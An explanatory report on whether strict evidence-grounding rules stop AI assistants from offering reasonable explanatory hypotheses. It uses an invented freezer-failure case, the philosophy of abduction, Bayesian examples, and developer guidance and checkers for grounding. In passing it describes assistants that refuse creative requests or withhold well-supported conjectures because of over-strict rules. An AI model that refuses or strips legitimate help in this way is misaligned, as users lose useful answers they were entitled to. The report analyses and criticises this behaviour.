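# Do strict evidence-grounding rules suppress legitimate abductive inference in AI assistants?

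## What do grounding rules require, and what is abductive inference?

A grounding rule is a requirement that identified evidence, usually a set of supplied documents, support what an AI assistant says. Developers impose such rules because large language models, the programs behind the assistants, sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or that nothing in the documents supports. Abductive inference is reasoning from observations to a hypothesis that would explain them, where the observations do not guarantee that the hypothesis is true. Doctors, geologists and intelligence analysts do a great deal of it. The trouble comes with a strict grounding rule, under which the assistant must leave out any claim that the sources neither state nor entail. (One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is.)

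In an invented case, the manager of a cold store gives an assistant five documents and asks why a freezer room warmed up early on Sunday morning. The temperature log shows the air rising from −20 °C at 02:10 to −9 °C at 03:40, then falling back. The door log shows the door shut all night. A notice from the electricity supplier reports no outage. A work order records that a technician replaced the room's defrost timer at 16:00 on Saturday. The last document is a page of the timer's manual, which explains that the timer periodically stops the cooling and heats the coils to clear them of ice, and that the installer sets how long this lasts.

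Most people who read all five documents will suspect that the technician set the defrost period too long. None of the documents contains that explanation, and together they don't establish it, since a fan could have stalled and restarted, or the temperature probe could have given false readings for an hour and a half. The suspicion is still useful because it gives the manager something to check first, and checking takes a minute. An assistant under a strict grounding rule would delete it and return only a summary of the manager's own documents, covering the temperatures, the shut door, the absence of an outage and the time of the repair. It would probably also drop the advice to look at the timer, since the suspicion was the only reason for it.

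### Deduction, induction and abduction

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) gave abduction its logical form. In 1878 he explained it with three statements about a bag of beans: a rule about the bag, a fact about where some beans came from, and a fact about their colour. Each kind of inference takes two of the statements as given and concludes the third.

| Inference | Given | Concluded |
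|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Every bean in the bag is white. This handful came from the bag. | This handful is white. |
| Induction | This handful came from the bag. This handful is white. | Every bean in the bag is white. |
| Abduction | Every bean in the bag is white. This handful is white. | This handful came from the bag. |

Only the deduction's conclusion is guaranteed by its premises. The induction fails if there is a black bean at the bottom of the bag, and the abduction fails if the handful came from somewhere else. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, reports Peirce's summary of the difference: deduction proves that something must be, induction shows that something actually is, and abduction merely suggests that something may be.

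Peirce later gave abduction a more general form, which the survey also reproduces. Someone observes a surprising fact; if a certain hypothesis were true, the fact would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Suspecting a hypothesis is a much weaker conclusion than asserting it. The claim "these records give reason to suspect the timer" can be quite well supported by the records even if they leave open whether the technician set the timer wrongly.

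Philosophers disagree about what "abduction" covers. According to Salimi and colleagues, the standard reading of Peirce limits it to inventing hypotheses. Most recent writers equate it with "inference to the best explanation", a term Gilbert Harman introduced in 1965, and also include choosing among the hypotheses. The survey includes both stages, generation and selection. In the cold store, thinking of the timer, the fan and the probe as possible causes is generation, and putting the timer first is selection. A strict grounding rule prevents both, because no document mentions any of the three as a cause.

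Abduction carries no guarantee because the available evidence fits more than one explanation, a problem called underdetermination. More evidence can resolve this. If a second probe had recorded the same temperatures, a fan log had shown the fan turning all night, and further records had ruled out every other explanation, the timer explanation would follow from the records by elimination, and the inference would be deductive instead of abductive.

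### Two faults under one name

Grounding rules exist to prevent "hallucination", a term that covers both false statements and statements inconsistent with the source. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, defines a hallucination as text that is "factually incorrect or inconsistent with the given context". In *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) similarly define faithfulness as alignment with the ground truth or the source material. They also note that the two kinds of alignment need different tests, because a summary can be checked against its source alone, whereas checking the answer to an open question requires a known right answer.

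Faithfulness should be distinguished from factual correctness. Faithfulness, in the narrow sense, means agreement with the supplied sources, whether or not they are true, while factual correctness means agreement with the world, whether or not a supplied source contains the fact. Suppose the technician replaced the timer on Sunday afternoon, after the warming, but wrote "Saturday" on the work order. An assistant that repeats "Saturday" is faithful but wrong. If instead the work order is accurate and the defrost period really was too long, an assistant that blames the timer is correct but has gone beyond its sources. A strict grounding rule protects faithfulness directly, but it protects factual correctness only as far as the sources are right. A "hallucination rate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the testers counted unsupported statements or false ones.

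Fabrication is presenting as real an observation, source, quotation or result that does not exist. For example, the assistant would be fabricating if it wrote that the timer's display showed a 90-minute defrost when nobody had recorded the display. A labelled conjecture is presented as a hypothesis, with the real evidence for it and the inferential step shown. In a case this simple, a reader can easily tell the two apart. But a rule that tests only whether a sentence is in the documents does not distinguish them, because neither one is.

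### How developers impose a rule

**An instruction in the prompt** is the easiest method to apply. Anthropic's guide offers a sample prompt for writing a press release from a set of company documents. Claude drafts the text, looks for a direct quotation to support each claim, and replaces any claim that lacks one with empty brackets. In the cold-store case, an assistant following this procedure might well include the timer in its draft and then remove it, so the manager would see only the brackets. The guide also recommends telling Claude to use the supplied documents and not its general knowledge, and explicitly allowing it to say that it doesn't know, which researchers call abstention.

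Putting a rule in a prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow it. According to Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide*, the model may drop a prohibition that appears too early in a complicated request, so Google recommends putting prohibitions at the end. The guide was written for a model that is no longer Google's newest.

In **retrieval with required citations**, a program finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and gives them to the model, which answers from them and cites the passages it used. Google's NotebookLM, now called Gemini Notebook (Woodward, 2026, *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*), is a consumer product that works from the user's own documents. In *Use chat in NotebookLM*, a help page from before the renaming, Google says that chat responses draw only on the sources users have uploaded, with direct quotations as citations. Google also warns that the chat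 may refuse more creative requests, such as one for a new ending to a short story.

Anthropic's *Citations* page for developers describes a feature that splits documents into sentences and links Claude's claims to particular sentences. Anthropic guarantees that these links are valid, meaning that each leads to a real place in a supplied document. This rules out invented references, but it doesn't guarantee that the cited sentence supports the claim. The company's *Search results* page describes the same treatment for passages that a developer's own search tools return.

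Citation rules also differ somewhat from grounding rules, though people often equate the two. The sample instructions in OpenAI's *Citation formatting* tell the model to cite only retrieved sources that directly support the text and, where the developer has placed the documents in the prompt, never to cite outside knowledge. These instructions restrict what the model may cite, so a sentence with no citation doesn't break them unless the developer also requires a citation for every claim.

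A separate program can filter the finished answer before the user sees it. *Grounding Policy*, from the software vendor Waxell, documents one such filter. A developer can set it to block an answer that contains no citations or only warn about it, and can set a minimum grounding score for each claim, from 0 to 1, with a default of 0.7. *Trustworthy grounded applications*, a guide from another vendor, Gloo, explains that this kind of check is useful because the model still returns a fluent and complete answer when retrieval finds nothing. Gloo advises developers to first check whether retrieval found anything and, if it didn't, either decline to answer or label the response as not drawn from the sources. A conjecture would reach the user if it were labelled but not if it were blocked. However, Gloo's label covers the whole response, so it would not help a reader identify one guess among four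 documented facts.

**A reward in training.** Developers can train a model by scoring its answers and adjusting it to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the score depends on whether the sources support the answer, the model learns to stay close to them, even without an instruction in the prompt. None of the guides named here documents such a reward. OpenAI comes closest in its citation guide, where it recommends citation markers that closely match those used in training its models. That shows OpenAI trains its models on the form of citations, but not whether it also rewards answers that the sources support. Of the four methods, this one would be the hardest for an outsider to detect, because a user who meets an overcautious assistant has no prompt or filter setting to inspect.

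### How strict a rule can be

A prompt or a filter can impose either a lax rule or a strict one, so the method is a poor guide to how much a rule forbids. Strictness depends on the relation the rule requires between the sources and the claim, and there are at least four possible relations. Each example in the table passes the rule in its own row and fails the rules in the rows above it.

| Level | A claim may appear if | Example from the cold store |
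|---|---|---|
| 1. Stated | a source says it | The room reached −9 °C at 03:40. |
| 2. Entailed | the sources entail it | The room warmed by 11 degrees in an hour and a half. |
| 3. Entailed with common knowledge | the sources plus common knowledge entail it | The air never became warm enough to melt ice. |
| 4. Step shown | its premises are traceable and the step from them is visible | The new timer may be running too long a defrost. The warming began about ten hours after the repair, with the door shut and no outage, and a long defrost would produce it. A stalled fan or a faulty probe would also fit. |

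Google's Gemini 3 guide contains a clear example of the stated-only rule. The sample prompt forbids the model to use its own knowledge or common sense, or to infer anything from the facts it has, and requires it to treat whatever the context does not mention as "completely untruthful". If the exact answer is not written in the context, the model must reply that the information is not available. The manager who asked why the room warmed up would get only that reply. Google offers this prompt for keeping the model inside a supplied scenario that may contradict the real world, such as one in which crabs are fictional. The rule would be a bad general policy for handling evidence, because it turns "no document mentions a fan fault" into "there was no fan fault". OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* cautions that absence of evidence should not automatically become a factual "no".

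Google does not recommend a blanket ban on inference for ordinary work either. The same guide warns that an open-ended instruction such as "do not infer" may make the model fail at basic logic, arithmetic, or combining facts from different parts of a document. Its example is a question about a company's profit, which may well require subtraction. Google's suggested replacement is an entailment rule that tells the model to make calculations and logical deductions from the provided text without using outside information.

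Allowing the assistant to use common knowledge brings the rule closer to how people ordinarily read. Nobody would accuse the assistant of inventing things for knowing that ice melts at 0 °C. But it is hard to say where common knowledge stops, since a refrigeration engineer's includes much that the manager's does not.

Even if we draw that line generously, it still excludes abductive conclusions. The sources entail a hypothesis only if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation where the sources are true. When the evidence is underdetermined, a rival explanation could be true instead, so the sources don't entail the hypothesis. Extra knowledge helps only if it rules out every rival, and then the conclusion is a deduction, as with the second probe and the fan log. An engineer who knows everything about defrost timers in general still can't deduce from these five documents that this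 timer was at fault.

An assistant under an entailment rule could partly get around this by saying that nothing in the documents excludes the timer, which is true and follows from them. But the documents also don't exclude the fan, the probe, or someone with a heat lamp who hid in the room before the night began. The suspicion was useful because it singled out one explanation, and the statement satisfies the rule by no longer doing so.

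A step-shown rule allows the suspicion, but it still forbids some claims. It rules out the fabricated 90-minute reading, because the premise cannot be traced to any document, and a bare "the timer did it", because the reader cannot see how the assistant reached that conclusion. A poor hypothesis can still pass if the assistant states the premises and reasoning behind it, so the rule lets readers inspect a conjecture but does not ensure that it is good.

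Among the makers' guides, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* comes closest to a step-shown rule, in its sample block of grounding rules. Under these rules, the model should base its claims only on the provided context or its tools' output, and should narrow the answer or say that it cannot support the claim when the context is insufficient. It should also label any statement that is an inference rather than a directly supported fact. The rules don't ask it to show the inferential step, so "Inference: the timer caused the warming" would comply while giving the manager nothing to check. OpenAI's current guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, has no such block. It suggests that the model make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them, but the purpose is to get on with a task when some detail is unclear, not to explain evidence.

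Whether strict grounding rules suppress abductive inference therefore depends on the rule. An assistant that follows a rule at any of the first three levels exactly cannot offer an explanation that the evidence leaves open, however good the explanation is. This follows from the rules themselves, so it needs no experiment. The step-shown level allows any conjecture whose grounds the assistant can set out. How closely real assistants follow their instructions has to be tested, and the instructions are often vague. For example, "Use only the documents provided" could mean any of the four levels. Google's warning about "do not infer" suggests that a model may apply such wording more strictly than its author intended.

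## When is an inference to an explanation legitimate?

How good an explanation has to be depends on what the speaker claims for it. "The timer might have caused this", "check the timer first" and "the timer caused this" are three different claims, and the cold-store documents could justify the first two without justifying the last. Philosophers have used "abduction" for the reasoning behind all three, which explains some of the disagreement over whether it is a legitimate way to reason.

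### Producing, pursuing and accepting a hypothesis

Somebody has to think of the timer before anyone can assess it. Peirce believed that people do this by a kind of instinct. In *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*, Mohammadian recounts Peirce's observation that a physicist with a strange result could invent trillions of hypotheses, including one about the conjunctions of the planets, yet comes close to the right one within a dozen guesses. Peirce still thought a given guess was more likely to be wrong than right, though not overwhelmingly so. Someone who has merely thought of a hypothesis that would explain the facts can say only that it is possible.

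In Peirce's formula for abduction, we observe a surprising fact, note that it would be a matter of course if a certain hypothesis were true, and conclude that there is reason to suspect the hypothesis is true. This doesn't describe how anyone thinks of a hypothesis because, as Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958, the hypothesis already appears in the premises, so somebody must have thought of it beforehand. Frankfurt also considered reading the formula as a way to pick out hypotheses worth investigating. He rejected that too, because infinitely many hypotheses might account for the same fact and the formula would approve them all. Igor Douven, who discusses both objections in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, doubts the second, since a hypothesis can imply a fact without explaining it satisfactorily.

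Peirce's words fit the reading about investigation rather well. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) he said that abduction "commits us to nothing" and merely puts a hypothesis on "our docket of cases to be tried". The main consideration at this stage is how much money, time and energy the trial would take. Peirce would test a hypothesis that takes two or three days before one that takes a month, even if the quicker one seemed a good deal less likely.

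Mohammadian's example is the unexplained noise that the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found in their antenna in the mid-1960s. They could test whether it came from New York City by pointing the antenna at the city. Testing whether the pigeons nesting inside the antenna caused it meant evicting them and washing out their droppings, and testing the effect of a recent nuclear explosion took a long period of observation. All three hypotheses were wrong, as the noise was radiation left over from the Big Bang, but it made sense to start with the ones that were easiest to test. A hypothesis can come early in Peirce's order of testing without being close to the truth, so "check the timer first" can be good advice even if the timer turns out to be working.

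In his Harvard lectures, *Pragmatism*, Peirce required a hypothesis to explain the facts and to be capable of experimental verification. He also discussed a much stricter rule, which he attributed to the French philosopher Auguste Comte, that people should admit a hypothesis only so far as they can directly perceive its truth. Peirce replied that this rule refutes itself, because it is an opinion about more than anyone perceives. His reply doesn't refute a grounding rule that lets an assistant say only what its evidence states, because that rule is an instruction, not an opinion. But it does count against defending such a rule as a general account of good reasoning.

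Someone who accepts a hypothesis takes it to be true, or probably true. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, describes this as inferring the hypothesis that would, if correct, best explain the evidence. For example, an astronomer infers that a star is moving away because its recession would best explain the red-shift in its light. Lipton uses "best" to mean "loveliest", the explanation that would provide the most understanding if it were true. He rejects "most probable" because telling scientists to infer the most probable explanation would give them little guidance. He argues that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, though the two can differ. It is very likely that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power", but this explains almost nothing.

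A lovely explanation often accounts for a contrast. Lipton's example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician who investigated why women in his hospital were dying of childbed fever. Almost all the cases came from one of two maternity wards, so a harmful influence over the whole district could not explain the difference. Medical students who came straight from autopsies examined women in that ward but not in the other. After Semmelweis had the students disinfect their hands, cases in that ward fell, which added a second contrast, between the periods before and after disinfection. The cold-store manager can similarly ask why the room warmed up this Sunday and not last Sunday. That contrast favours the timer, because it is the only part that the documents record as having changed.

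Even so, Lipton thinks that scientists should infer the best available explanation only when it is also good enough, and that they may reasonably infer nothing. He also concedes that it is quite unclear why the explanation that would give the deepest understanding should be the most likely to be true.

### What an overlooked rival does to the odds

A short calculation using Bayes' rule shows how much the acceptance of a hypothesis depends on which rivals are listed. Each hypothesis has a prior, which is its probability before considering the evidence, and a likelihood, which is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Its posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products for all the listed hypotheses. The calculation assumes that exactly one of the listed hypotheses is true.

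Suppose a refrigeration engineer hears only that a freezer log shows a warm spell with the door shut. From experience, she gives a faulty probe a prior of 0.5, an overlong defrost 0.3 and a stalled fan 0.2. She then learns that the temperature rose and fell smoothly a few hours after someone replaced the defrost timer. She judges that the probability of this pattern is 0.1 given a faulty probe, 0.6 given an overlong defrost and 0.2 given a stalled fan. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.05, 0.18 and 0.04, which add up to 0.27. The posterior probability of an overlong defrost is therefore 0.18 divided by 0.27, or about 67%.

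A colleague then asks about the compressor, which can overheat, cut out and start again once it has cooled. The engineer agrees she should have given this explanation a prior of 0.3, and puts its likelihood at 0.8. Priors must add up to 1, so she multiplies the other three priors by 0.7.

| Hypothesis | Likelihood | Prior, three rivals | Posterior | Prior, four rivals | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
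| Faulty probe | 0.1 | 0.50 | 19% | 0.35 | 8% |
| Overlong defrost | 0.6 | 0.30 | 67% | 0.21 | 29% |
| Stalled fan | 0.2 | 0.20 | 15% | 0.14 | 7% |
| Compressor cut-out | 0.8 | not considered | n/a | 0.30 | 56% |

The timer has gone from probably being the cause to probably not being the cause, although the log hasn't changed and the engineer's initial arithmetic was correct. Her 67% was right on the assumption that her list included the true explanation. The timer explanation is still 3.6 times as probable as the faulty probe, because scaling all the old priors by the same factor doesn't change their ratios.

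Bayes' rule doesn't specify how to choose priors. According to Douven's *Abduction* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011, revised 2025), mainstream Bayesians accept any set of priors that obeys the laws of probability. Lipton proposed using the quality of an explanation to set them. This is risky because people sometimes grossly overrate simple explanations compared with complicated ones, as the psychologist Tania Lombrozo found in 2007. Douven also cites experiments in which people who could think of an explanation for a possible event tended to overestimate its probability. But in his own experiments, participants who gave more weight to explanatory considerations tended to be more accurate. Explanatory quality is probably best used as a rough guide when the alternative is a blind guess.

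### The best of a bad lot

In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that people can compare only the explanations they have thought of, so the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". Anyone who reasonably thinks the winner is probably true must also think that the list probably contains the true explanation. The compressor example illustrates the problem. In the corrected calculation, the engineer's original three hypotheses have a combined probability of only 44%, so none of them could have passed 50%. Van Fraassen saw little reason to suppose that people have a special gift for thinking of the true explanation. Peirce's guessing instinct would be such a gift, but Peirce never claimed it was reliable enough to make testing unnecessary.

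In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén adapts an example from van Fraassen. Someone hears scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, and finds that the cheese has gone. The person considers three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, but believing it would be absurd.

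Adding "none of the above" to the list would ensure that it contains the truth, and Lipton once suggested something like this. But as Douven explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "none of the above" usually makes no definite predictions, so nobody can say how well it explains the evidence. The engineer could prudently have set aside a prior of 0.3 for causes she hadn't thought of, but she wouldn't have known how likely those causes were to produce such a log. If they could never produce it, the probability that the timer is the cause stays at 67%, and if they would always produce it, that probability drops to 26%. This range doesn't settle whether the timer is more likely than not to be the cause.

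Lipton also argued that the objection undermines itself. Van Fraassen grants that scientists can rank the theories they have. Lipton replied that they could do this reliably only if their background theories were roughly true. He added that those theories came from earlier rounds of inventing and ranking, so scientists must be fairly good at inventing true ones. Dellsén's answer, which seems right, is that "reliably" has two meanings here. Scientists may be good at ranking theories by the evidence they have, but this doesn't require true background theories, because evidence can mislead. For example, geologists once ranked fixed continents above drifting ones because they had better evidence for fixed continents. Ranking theories by their closeness to the truth would require true background theories, but scientists can't directly tell how close a theory is.

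Another reply, made by Jonah Schupbach in 2014, is that a bad list of explanations is no fault of inference to the best explanation, because any form of inference gives bad results from bad material. But the premises in the cheese example are true. The person did hear scratching, and the prank is the best of the three explanations considered. The inference still leads to an improbable conclusion, which a valid deduction from true premises never does.

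Lipton and Alan Musgrave proposed that the winning explanation must be "good enough" as well as best. This requirement would rule out the prank, but it would help less with the engineer, whose timer hypothesis was sensible. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, gives an example of the same problem. A man finds a mess in the kitchen he shares with two roommates. He is angry with one of them and immediately concludes that this roommate made it, without considering the other. His explanation is plausible and he knows of no rival, but he isn't justified in believing it. Davey adds that requiring a minimum number of hypotheses wouldn't help, because an angry man could think of seven and still leave out the other roommate.

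Davey's remedy is to require that the hypothesis be the best of all the explanations easily available to the person making the inference, including those they would find by thinking more calmly, checking a textbook or asking a knowledgeable friend. This resolves the kitchen example, and the engineer's too if her handbook covers compressor cut-outs, but not cases where even the experts lack the right idea. In the 1820s, Augustin Fresnel's wave theory was the best available account of light, but many physicists withheld belief, partly because it couldn't explain how certain substances interacted with light. Davey therefore also requires good reason to think that the hypothesis would remain the best if inquiry freely continued.

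Davey argues that a severe test can provide such a reason, even though nobody can examine rivals that nobody has imagined. A severe test, in the philosopher Deborah Mayo's sense, is one that a hypothesis would very probably fail if it were false. A detective who learns that the killer was under six feet tall can rule out every taller person without interviewing any of them. In the same way, a second probe that agreed with the first would rule out every fault confined to the first probe, including faults that nobody has thought of.

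The engineer can also test the timer explanation severely. Suppose she runs the timer through a cycle and measures a 90-minute defrost, a result with a probability of 0.95 if an overlong defrost caused the warming and only 0.02 if anything else did. The probability of the timer explanation then rises from 29% to about 95%. If she had never heard of the compressor, it would have risen from 67% to about 99%. Overlooking the compressor therefore changes the probability by 38 percentage points before the test and by about four after it.

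Davey admits that his repair may make inference to the best explanation redundant, because evidence that strong might justify the hypothesis directly. Others prefer to weaken the conclusion. Theo Kuipers proposed inferring only that the best hypothesis is closer to the truth than its listed rivals, which can hold even if the list is missing a rival. Dellsén, following Peirce, would treat the best hypothesis as a working hypothesis for further investigation. Shaffer (2021), in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, argues that van Fraassen holds people to an ideal standard of rationality they cannot meet, and so defends provisionally accepting the best known explanation. Davey replies that such provisional acceptance is sensible but falls short of belief, which is what van Fraassen was questioning.

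For an assistant, the weaker conclusions are often enough. The manager can check the timer without first believing that it was at fault. The bad-lot objection is much less damaging to someone who offers the best available explanation as the next thing to check than to someone who reports it as true.

### Alternatives that nobody has conceived

Van Fraassen argued that the true explanation might not be among those considered. Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have usually missed serious alternatives. According to Votsis's review of the book, Stanford's historical claim is that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the theories they held. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably in the same position. According to *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"*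 (2025), this induction draws on all domains and periods of science.

Stanford criticizes eliminative inference, in which someone rules out all the rival explanations and accepts whatever is left. This is reliable only if the list of candidates includes the serious possibilities, and the historical record suggests that scientists' lists often haven't. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, traces the worry to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked whether anyone would dare to assert that "no other hypothesis is imaginable".

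Davey finds this too pessimistic, because many explanations survive the theories that first supplied them. Newton's explanation of the planets' motions is still correct, although physicists now derive it as a limiting case of general relativity. Mizrahi replies in *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections* (2016) with a parallel induction on the history of philosophy. If past failures to think of rival theories count against present science, then past failures to think of objections should count against present philosophy, including the view that we shouldn't believe our best scientific theories. Mizrahi's argument challenges Kyle Stanford's conclusion, but it is no reason to think that a particular list of candidate explanations is complete.

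How much the problem matters depends on the subject. Refrigeration engineers have seen many freezer rooms fail, so if one engineer overlooks a cause, another has usually seen it, and the first can ask around or check the manual. But on a question at the edge of physics, there may be nobody to ask.

### Working conditions

None of these philosophers offers a checklist, but their arguments support five conditions for a legitimate explanatory inference.

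1. The observations are real, and a reader can trace them. An assistant that invented the 90-minute defrost reading would wrongly raise the timer explanation from 29% to 95% in the engineer's calculation, so a made-up observation can do far more damage than a weak guess.

2. The speaker has looked for rivals and names the serious ones. The geologist T. C. Chamberlin made a method of keeping several hypotheses in play. Someone who only recommends checking the timer needs to look less hard than someone who blames it, and Davey's standard of what is easily available is a reasonable minimum for the latter.

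3. The speaker states how the hypothesis would produce the evidence. "A long defrost heats the coils while the cooling is off, so the air warms and then recovers" meets this condition. "The timer malfunctioned" is close to explaining sleep by a dormative power.

4. The speaker's confidence is in proportion to the evidence and leaves room for causes not on the list. "The best of the three explanations I considered" is a safer claim than "67% likely", which quietly assumes that there is no fourth.

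5. Some practicable observation would count against the hypothesis, and the speaker says what it is. Peirce thought that a hypothesis on which nobody can base a verifiable prediction should carry a mark to show that it is only a convenient way of thinking.

A step-shown grounding rule enforces the first and third conditions. It doesn't make an assistant look for rival explanations, moderate its confidence or propose a test, so a developer who wants those has to ask for them separately. The conditions apply to anyone who offers a conjecture, and a reader can check them without first deciding whether language models perform abduction. The engineer's original answer was a good enough reason to check the timer before calling anyone out on a Sunday, but it failed as a final diagnosis because she had missed a common fault and left no probability for it.

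## How do grounding checks treat a claim that no source states?

The programs that check an assistant's answer before anyone reads it mostly can't assess a conjecture on its merits, the way a refrigeration engineer can assess one about a defrost timer. Their makers designed them to check whether the supplied documents support a sentence, and the documents usually don't support a conjecture.

### From an answer to a verdict

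Suppose the cold-store assistant writes: "The door stayed shut all night and the supplier reported no outage. A technician had replaced the defrost timer on Saturday, so the new timer is probably running too long a defrost." Many checks first split an answer like this into separate claims. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a checking model of the same name, includes a prompt that gives a language model six sample sentences, each followed by the facts it contains. For example, a sentence about two wrestling championships is split into one fact about each winner. Another prompt is used to rewrite claims that don't make sense alone, for instance by replacing "it" with a name.

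None of the six sample sentences contains "probably" or "so". A model that imitates them closely may well shorten the assistant's last sentence to "The new timer is running too long a defrost", which drops the hedge and the link between the conjecture and its evidence.

The checker then compares each claim with the documents. Some checkers are small models that developers have trained on pairs of texts, with labels to show whether the first text entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers call this task natural language inference. Other checkers are general-purpose language models with instructions to act as a judge. A judge usually returns a verdict, while a small model usually returns a score from 0 to 1, and the developer has to choose a threshold. Si and colleagues used 0.5 for two of the models they tested, somewhat below the default of 0.7 in Waxell's filter. With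 invented scores, the result might look like this:

| Claim | Score | Verdict at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The door stayed shut all night. | 0.98 | supported |
| The supplier reported no outage. | 0.97 | supported |
| A technician replaced the defrost timer on Saturday. | 0.96 | supported |
| The new timer is running too long a defrost. | 0.04 | unsupported |

Finally, the program combines the verdicts. When Si and colleagues split a claim into several facts, the claim passes only if every fact passes. If a developer applies the same rule to a whole answer, an answer with three documented facts and one conjecture fails because of the conjecture. The program then blocks or flags the answer, depending on what the developer chose.

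The score of 0.04 estimates whether the documents entail the claim that the timer is at fault, not the probability that the claim is true. The engineer put that probability at 29% after she remembered the compressor. In the training data, the "neither" label covers everything from the nearly certain to the absurd, so "The technician keeps a parrot" would also score about 0.04. A better checker would push both scores closer to zero. Lowering the threshold is therefore an unreliable way to admit good conjectures and keep out bad ones.

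Some checkers judge an answer whole instead of splitting it into claims. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on four collections of human-labelled summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good summaries a checker passes and the share of bad ones it catches, so blind guessing scores about 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 73.0% when it judged claim by claim and 77.4% when it judged whole summaries with the best prompt. The prompts differed in other ways too, so splitting may not account for the gap. Si and colleagues found that splitting raised their own model's average score only from 86.4 to 86.6 out of 100, while multiplying the running cost by two to four. Judging the answer whole probably gives a conjecture a better chance of passing, since the judge can at least see the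 reasons given for it.

### A formal definition with a gap in it

In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) give the clearest account of what these checks look for. They thought earlier tests were vague about how much outside knowledge a faithful sentence may use. In their main example, a document says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and a summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. The summary follows from the document only if the reader knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket. To handle such cases, they built VeriGray, a collection of summaries whose sentences they sorted into formally defined classes.

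Let D be the document, E external knowledge about the world, and s a sentence of the summary. D ⊨ s means that D entails s, D ⊭ s means that it doesn't, ¬s is the denial of s, and D ∪ E is the document combined with the external knowledge. E excludes knowledge of the language itself, because nobody can read the document without it. This report adds the cold-store examples.

| Class | Condition | Cold-store example |
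|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, and D contains an equivalent of everything s mentions | The door stayed shut all night. |
| Implicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, but D doesn't spell it out | The room warmed by 11 degrees. |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | The door stood open at 03:00. |
| Out-Dependent | D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s | The air never became warm enough to melt ice. |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and D ∪ E ⊭ s | The new timer is running too long a defrost. |

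Two more classes are No-Fact, for sentences such as "would you like to learn more?", and Ambiguous, for sentences whose different readings belong in different classes.

Once a sentence states a fact, the remaining tests check only whether the evidence entails it, not how probable it is. A hypothesis is therefore Fabricated whether the evidence makes it 95% likely or 1% likely. The made-up report that the timer's display showed a 90-minute defrost is Fabricated too, so a probable explanation falls in the same class as the invented observations that grounding rules exist to prevent. The name is harsher than the definition, since a sentence can be Fabricated even if nobody made up an observation.

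The conjecture about the timer would stay Fabricated even if it were true, until the manager read the setting and added a sixth document. The annotators searched the web, and they had to cite a reliable page, such as one on Wikipedia or a news site, before choosing Out-Dependent. No web page records the setting of a timer in somebody's cold store. On paper, the sentence may still be only Out-Dependent, because if E covers the whole world and the timer really is set too long, D ∪ E entails it.

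Hedging the claim doesn't clearly make it acceptable. In their prompt for language models doing the same classification, Ding and colleagues allow a sentence to be less certain than the document, but instruct the model to consider Fabricated if the sentence is more certain. A summary can therefore soften what the document states, but the cold-store documents don't state any cause to soften. "The timer may be running too long a defrost" follows from the documents if it means only that they don't rule this out, but not if it means that they give reason to suspect it. Perhaps a careful annotator would call the sentence Ambiguous.

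VeriGray contains 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences. Two graduate students labelled the sentences, and five language models helped look for mistakes. About 74% of the sentences were faithful, 12% were Fabricated, 9% were Out-Dependent and fewer than 1% were Ambiguous. The passages came from an earlier test built from passages on which automatic checkers disagreed, so the rates for ordinary documents may be quite different.

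The 12% comes to roughly 245 sentences, but the Fabricated label doesn't separate reasonable guesses from mistakes, so this isn't a count of suppressed hypotheses. In one published example, a summary misreads its source, saying that a golfer tied a record with two holes-in-one when the record was for five holes-in-one by all the players that day. Summaries of short news passages also seldom call for an explanation.

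### The grow house

Vectara, which sells a hallucination detector, describes a borderline case in *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* A news passage says that the search of a warehouse near Ashbourne found plants in what police called "an elaborate grow house", and that a man was arrested. DeepSeek's R1 model summarised this as the discovery of an elaborate cannabis grow house, although the passage doesn't mention cannabis. Vectara reports that the word was correct but still counts it as a "benign" hallucination.

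The step to "cannabis" fits Peirce's pattern rather well. An elaborate indoor plantation, a police search and an arrest would be an odd combination if the plants were ordinary, and cannabis makes all three a matter of course. There are rivals. A stolen orchid collection would explain the police and the arrest, though not so easily the building, and a tomato grower who had bypassed his electricity meter would explain everything with a little effort. Because these remain possible, the passage doesn't entail cannabis. Suppose that police make arrests at 200 such places and that 196 of them hold cannabis. An assistant that always left the word out would avoid four errors, at the price of withholding the right word 196 times. (The four could be serious for the men concerned.)

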